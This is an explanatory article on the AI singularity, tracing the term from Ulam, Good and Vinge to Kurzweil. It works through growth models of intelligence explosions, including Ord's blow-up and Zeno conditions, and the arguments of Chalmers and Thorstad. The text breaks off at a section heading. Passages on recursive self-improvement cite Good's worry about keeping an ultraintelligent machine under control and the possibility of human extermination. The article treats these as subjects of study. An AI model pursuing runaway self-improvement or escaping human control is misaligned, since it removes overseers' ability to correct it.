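# The AI singularity as intelligence explosion and as productivity explosion

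## Where the word singularity came from

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "the singularity" means a future time when machines drive change so fast that the past is no longer a guide to it. Writers use the word in two main senses. In the first, usually called an intelligence explosion, AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until machine ability far exceeds human ability. In the second, AI takes over so much of an economy's work that output grows many times faster than before. One name for this is a "productivity explosion." The phrase has no settled definition, but a workable one is a lasting rise, caused by AI, in productivity growth to several times its historical rate.

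An intelligence explosion and a productivity explosion could happen together, but they need not. A machine could outthink every living scientist for some time before economic statistics showed any effect, and ordinary automation could greatly raise output without any machine redesigning itself.

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or otherwise irregular. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole. In the strict sense, a singularity in history would be a date at which some modelled quantity, such as output, goes to infinity. Some growth models produce such a date, but the people who popularised the word mostly did not mean it so literally.

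### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, not just one such as chess. Nobody has settled how many tasks that takes or which people to compare the machine with, so a forecast of AGI means little without a definition. Superintelligence is well beyond that level. Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, uses the term for minds "orders of magnitude more powerful than human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence this way. Neither term implies consciousness. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite chess programs as evidence that a machine can pursue goals intelligently without being conscious.

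Recursive self-improvement is the loop that might lead from AGI to superintelligence. AI helps build a more capable successor, which contributes more to building the next one. People may still take part. A company whose engineers use one model to write the training code for the next already has a weak form of the loop. Most of the disagreement is about how strong it can get.

On the economic side, gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists strip out inflation when they compare years. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people find better ways of working, but it also rises when each worker simply gets more equipment. Total factor productivity is output per unit of combined labour and capital, so it leaves out the effect of the extra equipment. In a standard textbook form,

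Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to capital, often about a third, and A is total factor productivity. Dividing both sides by L gives labour productivity, A × (K/L)^α. With α at 0.3, 10 percent more capital per worker raises labour productivity by about 3 percent even if A never moves. A boom in building data centres can therefore push up labour productivity without AI having made anything more efficient.

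People can also easily confuse a higher level of output with a higher growth rate. In an economy with an output of 100 that grows by 2 percent a year, AI might bring a one-time productivity gain of 10 percent, spread over five years, after which growth would return to 2 percent. Or AI might permanently raise the growth rate itself to 4 percent.

| Output, starting from 100 | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
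|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent growth throughout | 110 | 149 | 269 |
| One-off gain of 10 percent over the first five years | 121 | 163 | 296 |
| 4 percent growth for good | 122 | 219 | 711 |

For the first five years nobody could tell the one-off gain from the permanent change, because both economies grow at about 4 percent a year. After fifty years, the country with the one-off gain is 10 percent richer than it would have been without AI, and the country with the permanent change is more than two and a half times as rich as it would have been. The growth rate doesn't keep rising in either country, as it would have to for output to head towards a mathematical singularity.

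### Accelerating technology and ultraintelligent machines

Later writers trace the use of "singularity" for an event in history to an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. He died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

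That sentence is the only evidence. In it, technology and the human way of life accelerate, and "human affairs, as we know them" come to an end. It doesn't mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann was well placed to think of them, since the same memoir describes his work on computers and his unfinished theory of automata. It is also unclear whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's, because Ulam was describing a conversation and put none of it in quotation marks. Nearly fifty years later, Kurzweil printed a shortened version of the sentence as something von Neumann "was quoted as saying".

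The word "essential" may matter, because an essential singularity has a specific meaning in complex analysis. The function 1/z gets very large near zero, but e^(1/z) has no limit there. It becomes enormous if z approaches zero from one side and approaches zero if z comes from the other, and in any neighbourhood of zero, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. It is unclear whether either man intended the technical meaning. But on the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's forecasts of world events as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the procedure in complex analysis for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. This procedure cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. If the phrase was a mathematician's joke, it was mainly about the failure of prediction at that point, and speed was secondary.

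The idea of an explosion in machine intelligence came separately, from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In the same few lines, he wrote that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work, and that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

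The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good developed the paper from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963 and finished it in May 1964, according to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

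This short passage became the standard statement of the idea, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* still starts from it. Much of the rest of the paper is about how the brain stores and recalls meanings, because Good believed that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding human thought better.

Good described an acceleration in the ability of machines to design machines. He used the word "explosion" rather than "singularity", and in this passage he did not claim that the aftermath was unknowable. He left open whether people could keep control.

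### Vinge and the limit of prediction

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, linked the word "singularity" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his writings.

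In the *Omni* piece, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist, because he could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless an intervening nuclear war slowed progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

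Ten years later, Vinge made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The paper listed AI as one of four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might tie people so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge expected the event within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been making similar predictions for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

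Vinge argued for a runaway by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests ideas by letting animals live or die, while humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and would make even more intelligent minds on an even shorter time scale. Progress in general would accelerate because something cleverer than a human was driving it, and more or less everything afterwards would be unpredictable. He described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he said he chose the word solely because things beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

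Vinge knew of Ulam's memoir, but he thought von Neumann had still had "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge the superhuman mind was essential, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took that prospect from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book predicted a golden age that was also the end of progress. A world of huge material abundance without superhuman minds was Vinge's picture of the singularity *failing* to happen. He did expect automation to move into higher and higher-level jobs, and the old predictions of true technological unemployment to finally come true, but he listed these as symptoms of the approaching singularity.

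Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, its performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge.

Other writers did not keep to his definition. The dictionary's second citation, from a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, describes the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people, and it does not mention greater intelligence.

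### Kurzweil's smooth curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dates the Singularity to around 2045, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*.

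Kurzweil bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution, first biological and then technological, inherently speeds up. He estimates that the rate at which people change their basic technical approaches doubles every decade. If the rate starts at one year's progress per year in 2000 and doubles every ten years, the total over a century is (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress at the speed of 2000. Kurzweil's own figure is on the order of twenty thousand. On the same scale, he counts the whole twentieth century as about twenty years. The arithmetic is sound, but the input is weak because nobody measures the "rate of paradigm shift" in agreed units. He supports his estimate with charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily. He answers the worry that he picked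 the events himself by combining fifteen lists from other people, though anyone compiling such a list may well remember recent events in finer detail.

Kurzweil illustrates the word with the curve of 1/x, but he says his growth rates stay finite. He places the Singularity in the "nearly vertical" part of an exponential curve, after what he calls the knee. Strictly speaking, an exponential curve has no knee. Moving ten doublings along it multiplies every value by 1,024 without changing the curve's shape, so where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he says that the Singularity will look like a break in history to unenhanced humans, but that people who have merged with their machines will see it differently.

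Kurzweil's book also includes Good's loop, in which machines improve their own designs in a cycle that gets faster and faster. Good thought this would cause an explosion, but Kurzweil thinks it will keep the existing trend going when human brains become too slow to do so. He therefore expects much less to become unpredictable than Vinge did. He finds it hard "although not impossible" to see past the event horizon, and he gives dates for his forecasts, such as computers passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's) by the end of the 2020s.

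Kurzweil also includes the size of the economy among the things that are accelerating, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a section called "The Singularity as Economic Imperative". *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) had opened with a joking promise of $40 trillion to anyone who read and understood the essay. Some readers took the economics seriously from the start. An article on the economics site Econlib (2005) said that if output per person more than quintupled by 2025, US foreign debt, the costs of Social Security and Medicare, and even the gloomier scenarios for global warming would become trivial. TCS Daily (2005) added that investors who extrapolate linearly would keep underestimating long-run growth, which might help explain why shares had returned so much more than safer assets.

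A fivefold rise in twenty years requires growth of about 8.4 percent a year, while growth of 2 percent a year produces a rise of about 50 percent. American output per person grew far less than fivefold. Still, by 2005 at least one reader was using Kurzweil as a source of growth forecasts, some time before economists gave "singularity" their own more exact meaning.

### Three schools

By 2007 the word had enough different uses that Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools of thought, in a blog post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) on 30 September. For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

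| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which allow fairly precise dates for new technologies | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds that improve on human intelligence will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
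| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent runs to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky himself |

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is claiming to predict what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. That person also assumes that progress will keep its old pace even after the minds behind it run at the speed of transistors, which the intelligence explosion school denies. Although Yudkowsky does not spell it out, the event horizon and intelligence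 explosion schools also conflict, because a forecast of a rapid ascent to superintelligence is a prediction about what happens past the horizon.

The strong event horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. Its supporting example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Predicting Deep Blue's individual moves would require playing chess at its level, but a spectator who barely knows the rules can predict that it will beat an amateur. Being unable to foresee a mind's choices therefore doesn't rule out predicting something about their results.

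The scheme classifies claims better than people, because some people made claims that fit more than one school. Vinge represents unpredictability, yet he based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady trend in computer hardware, which is accelerating-change reasoning. He also quoted Good's description of an intelligence explosion with approval, as "the essence of the runaway". Kurzweil's list of principles includes all three core claims. Ulam's sentence predates the schools by half a century, but its accelerating technology fits the first row of the table and its break in human affairs fits the second. Yudkowsky calls the event horizon the original meaning and credits Vinge with coining the word. Vinge did coin "technological singularity", but he acknowledged in 1993 that "singularity" had already been applied to human history.

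None of the schools is about output or wages. The economic sense is probably closest to accelerating change, since both deal with curves that someone could in principle plot. None of the schools requires anything to become infinite. Kurzweil's exponentials are finite at every date, the event horizon is a limit on what people can know, and Yudkowsky's explosion stops at the limits of physics.

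## When a growth model reaches infinity

Some of the simplest models of self-improving technology do reach infinity, and on a definite date. Whether a model does so depends on how strongly the growth of a quantity responds to the quantity's own size. A common way to write that response is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is whatever is growing (the ability of AI systems, for example), dA/dt is how much it gains per year, k sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the yearly gain by 2^p. At p = 0 the gain is the same every year, and A follows a straight line. At p = 1 the gain doubles whenever A does, so the percentage growth rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. Between 0 and 1, A still speeds up, but its percentage growth rate falls. Above 1 the percentage growth rate climbs as A climbs, and the model reaches infinity in finite time.

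Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50 percent a year, so that k is 0.5.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 8 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The formulas for the columns are (1 + 0.1t)^5, e^(0.5t) and 1/(1 − 0.1t)^5, where t is the number of years. In the third, the bracket shrinks to zero at year ten, so A becomes infinite. After one year the three cases are almost the same. Most of the growth in the last column comes at the very end, and A passes ten billion only about five weeks before the end of the tenth year.

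The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked out the general solution in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* after an exponent of 2 gave him a singularity he had not expected. Any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity, but the closer p is to 1, the later it occurs. With the starting values used here, the model reaches infinity after 2/(p − 1) years, which is 10 years for p = 1.2, 20 years for p = 1.1 and 200 years for p = 1.01.

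### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Super-exponential growth is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. In the equation above, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, but that is a peculiarity of the equation. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces kA^p with a general function f(A) and asks how long the climb to infinity takes. Each small step upward takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the speed, so the whole climb takes

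t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

with the integral running from the starting value to infinity. If the total is finite, the model has a singularity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It comes with the proviso that f(A) never falls to zero on the way, since growth would then stop.

With p = 1.2, the first doubling of A takes about 1.3 years, and each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore take ten years in total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. But shrinking times don't always have a finite sum. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes every number, so a model whose doubling times shrink like that speeds up forever and never reaches infinity.

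Growth can be very fast without a singularity. The standard example is f(A) = A log A. Moravec used a close relative, A(1 + log A), which still grows when A is 1. The solution to Moravec's version is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. With the same initial growth of 50 percent a year, A reaches about 72,000 after five years and more than 10^38 after nine. These values are far above those in the p = 1.2 column. Growth with p = 1.2 overtakes Moravec's version only about fifty millionths of a second before the end of year ten.

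Kurzweil preferred this form. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reproduces his argument, which starts from the value of a network. As the internet gains users, it becomes worth more to each of them, but this value rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so the total value grows as n log n. Ord quotes Kurzweil's other reason, that it is hard to see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

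Ord finds a similar account of AI plausible. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from each other, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. He concedes that in continuous models this happens only in a narrow range of cases. A little duplicated work, or ideas getting harder to find, would push growth out of that range.

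### Research comes in rounds

A differential equation assumes that the slightest gain in A immediately starts to produce further gains. Ord objects that AI developers design and train a model before they put it to work on the next one. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room. A smooth curve describes steps that short well enough, but a round of AI development may take months or years.

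In a model with discrete time steps, the next value of A is the current value plus f(A). Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. In the discrete version, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and so on. It grows enormously fast but stays finite at every step. A finite number of steps that each add a finite amount can't add up to infinity, whatever f is.

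The only way to reach a singularity is to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Ord calls the time that one turn of the loop takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He then proves that a stepped model has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
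- The gains in A add up to infinity. Ord calls this boundlessness.

The proof is short. If the first condition fails, the loop has turned only finitely many times by any given date, so A is still finite. If the second fails, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many turns. If both hold, the loop turns infinitely many times before a certain date, and A passes every finite level by then.

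Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one model, the generation times are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within about two years and a month. But the generation times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In another model, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This model does have a singularity, because the generation times have a finite sum while the tiny gains add up to infinity.

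Ord concludes that singular growth depends mostly on shortening the loop and hardly on the size of each gain. That is right about what makes growth reach infinity, but the second model takes about a hundred years to get there, and A is small for almost all of that time. The first model's growth would be far more violent to live through. The theorem sorts growth by whether it has a vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve goes straight up), not by its speed or danger.

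### Solomonoff's loop and a floor under it

An early model with a shrinking loop comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once machines could do the work of computer scientists, the combined community of human and artificial researchers would grow, and costs would fall faster in proportion. Twice as many researchers would halve the cost in two years instead of four. In symbols,

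dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

where c is the size of the research community (1 at the start), x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is spending on artificial researchers, and a is a constant that gives the four-year halving while c is 1. If R is 1, a year's budget at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth between 21 and 22. Spending less delays the singularity but never removes it.

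Solomonoff guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then but only about $100 million forty years later. If someone then spent $10 million a year, the infinity point would be about 11 years away. He added that "infinity is a bit high" and gave a lower estimate of a scientific community at least 100 times as large.

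In Ord's simplified version of the model, computing speed at first takes two years to double, and AI does all the work that keeps the doubling going. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The times 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. Yudkowsky had posted the same arithmetic to a mailing list in November 1996, with speed becoming infinite four years after machine researchers reach human level. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied on the list that computer power does not equal smartness, and that the doubling itself needed a more detailed argument.

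Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much the result depends on optimistic assumptions. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, progress looks like Moore's law for a long time, then bends upward and reaches infinity. Moravec thought this assumption too generous, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened the link between knowledge and speed. The singularity remained when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew in proportion to knowledge.

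In all these versions, the loop can become as short as the equations require. But someone has to make the faster chips, and a factory can't deliver a new generation every second. Suppose that no doubling in Ord's version can take less than three months.

| Year | Speed, no floor | Speed, three-month floor | Speed, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
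| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 8 |
| 10 | | 537 million | 32 |

For three years and nine months the floor makes no difference. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth of 16-fold a year. The floor removes the singularity, but growth is still extreme by any historical standard.

This outcome depends on each turn of the loop still only doubling the speed. If each turn multiplied the speed by a larger factor than the last, growth would stay super-exponential despite the floor, though it still wouldn't reach infinity. The doubling time would fall towards zero while the generation time stayed at three months. Ord warns against confusing the two.

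Ord thinks some floor is very likely. A loop that could improve AI might take decades if it involves developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months if it involves finding better ways to train a model, or seconds if it only changes the software around a finished model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes.

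From this he sketches how an intelligence explosion might go. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate rises and progress is super-exponential for a while. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally A approaches a ceiling and levels off. He assumes that each pass through the loop improves A by a constant factor, which nobody has established. Progress could also be worryingly fast without super-exponential growth. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress.

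### Where the model stops holding

Solomonoff wrote of the infinity in his own model that such a result in science usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere near that point. Sandberg compares it with gravity, where both Newton's and Einstein's theories contain singularities. Physicists treat these singularities as limits of the theories and keep using the theories everywhere else. He complains that many people dismiss the idea of a technological singularity because they assume it must involve a mathematical one, which they consider unphysical. Economists have sometimes avoided infinities by choosing equations for the growth of knowledge that can't produce them. Sandberg thinks that is unwarranted too, because a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time.

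In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that if human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted their curve to 24 historical estimates and found a growth exponent of about 2. One explanation for this growth pattern, which Sandberg traces to the economist Michael Kremer, is that more people make more inventions, which make it possible to feed more people. Time reported that von Foerster didn't really believe population would become infinite. In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the world has a little over eight billion people.

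Sandberg says that population stopped fitting the curve after 1970. Willms notes that in 1994 population was still ahead of von Foerster's schedule. Both can be right if population had run ahead of the curve before its growth slowed. Past population still fits a hyperbola (the curve that p = 2 produces) quite well. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds a hyperbolic trend from about 1700, with its singularity in 2030.

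As a model of population, von Foerster's equation also left out generation time. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* points out that even in a Garden of Eden, a population can at most double every generation. If generations have a fixed length, growth can be at most exponential. The actual slowdown had a different cause, and one interpretation Sandberg reports is that people began to have fewer children and invest more in each.

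A model that fails near its singularity can still be useful until it fails. Suppose the p = 1.2 example is accurate until A hits a ceiling of one million. The model then correctly predicts a millionfold rise and holds until about four and a half months into the tenth year. If the ceiling is ten billion, the model lasts only about half a year longer. It is therefore easy to estimate when the model will fail, but hard to estimate the level A will reach by then, which is what people mostly want to know.

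Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments. Progress might stop long before that, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or for lack of training data in some domains. He criticises the common assumption that an explosion would end only at perfect rationality. Different explosions could stop at different levels.

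### Infinities that come from the ruler

Some quantities can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. One is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If an AI system gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year, it completes an average of 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five years, and 100 after nine. After ten years it no longer fails, so the measure is infinite. These numbers follow the growth equation exactly, with p = 2, but over the same period accuracy rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent.

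Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning that it comes from the way something is measured rather than from the thing itself. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was of this kind. Ord thinks that the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves similarly. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon went to infinity, the model would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or at anything else the test leaves out.

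Even whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, says computer chess improved in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind it grew exponentially. The post measures skill in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent. But the Elo scale is essentially logarithmic, since each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by nearly 1.8. Plotted as odds, the same record is exponential. The post uses the straight line as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but Ord's point about scales considerably weakens that argument.

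Singular growth is more robust to this problem. If A goes to infinity on some date, the logarithm of A does too, on the same date. The problem remains when one measure is unbounded and the other has a maximum, as with time between failures and accuracy.

### What a few years of data can settle

In the simple equation, p is above 1 if each doubling of A more than doubles the yearly gain, and the equation then gives a date for the singularity. Ord argues that measuring p can't establish whether growth is singular once other equations are possible, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, and data cover only a finite range.

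Moravec's double exponential, for example, never reaches infinity, but if researchers fitted a growth exponent to it around A = 55, they would get 1.2, the same as in the model that reaches infinity at year ten. Its local exponent starts at 2 and falls towards 1 without ever reaching it. A would also stay finite at every date if its monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, although this looks explosive. It would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

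Near the borderline, measurement error makes it even harder to tell whether growth will lead to a singularity. With the starting values from the first table, p = 0.99 gives 82 after nine years, p = 1 gives 90, and p = 1.01 gives 100. Only p = 1.01 leads to a singularity, nearly two centuries later. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish these three cases.

Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether the exponent rises or falls as A grows, and how quickly and how far developers can shorten the loop. Developers could at least record the generation time directly, in days or months, without first agreeing on a scale for intelligence.

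## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Progress in AI would run away if it fed on itself strongly enough, but the equations alone give no reason to expect that it will. The usual reason is still the one from Good, that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will become at least as good as people at designing AI systems.
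2. Better designers make better designs, including designs for better designers.
3. The gains from one generation to the next do not shrink too fast.
4. Nothing outside the loop stops it.

If all four hold, AI ends up far beyond human ability. Most advocates also claim that this would happen quickly, which requires further assumptions about speed.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more precise in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for systems of at least human level, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, so his claim about speed is much weaker than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Each step holds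 only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

### Machines as designers

Chalmers has two main arguments that machines can reach human level. The brain is a physical system, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to copy its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose object that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can calculate, and John Searle objects that a perfect imitation of a brain might still lack a mind. Chalmers answers that the machine doesn't have to be an ordinary computer and only has to behave intelligently. A program that designed better AI would continue the cycle of improvement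 even if it understood nothing.

More awkwardly, the method that gets machines to human level might not take them any further. Human reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can get geniuses by doing it better. Copying a brain more exactly just gives the same mind again. Chalmers therefore needs what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thinks machine learning qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Human intelligence could still sit at a peak with no easy path upwards, but it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had recently reached the limit.

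The loop requires ability in AI research, not human-level ability in every area. Chalmers notes that it could in principle begin with a system well below human level that was good at improving itself. But AI research consists of many different tasks, and a machine might master most of them and fail at the rest. How much those failures matter depends on how easily good work on some tasks makes up for poor work on others.

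### Design ability without general intelligence

In his argument, Good treats intelligence as a single quantity. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts this assumption for most of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) but questions it at two points.

One problem is that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make someone better at designing computers. Many of Alan Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they were much worse at it. The other problem is the size of the increase in intelligence that hardware growth would imply. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and anyone who believes this should explain what that number means. If intelligence grew more slowly than hardware, then exponential growth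 in intelligence requires faster than exponential growth in hardware. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs. The chess and Go results are weak evidence, because ratings in those games are already logarithmic.

Chalmers anticipated part of the problem. He concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithm. So he also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence and instead uses two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability might be an example. H is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science,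 and H rises when G rises enough.

Suppose people can build a system with 1.1 times their own G. That system can then build one with at least 1.1 times its own G, and so on. After 49 generations, G is more than 100 times the human level. H rises too only if it stays connected to G. Chalmers finds such a connection more plausible for science than for happiness, and he suspects that intelligence may be more closely tied to calculation than to wisdom. An explosion in programming ability might therefore leave some human abilities unmatched.

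In this form the second premise is fairly easy to accept, because better programmers write better programs, and seeing this doesn't require a theory of general intelligence. Most of the difficulty is now in the third premise's claim of "at least a proportionate increase".

### Diminishing returns

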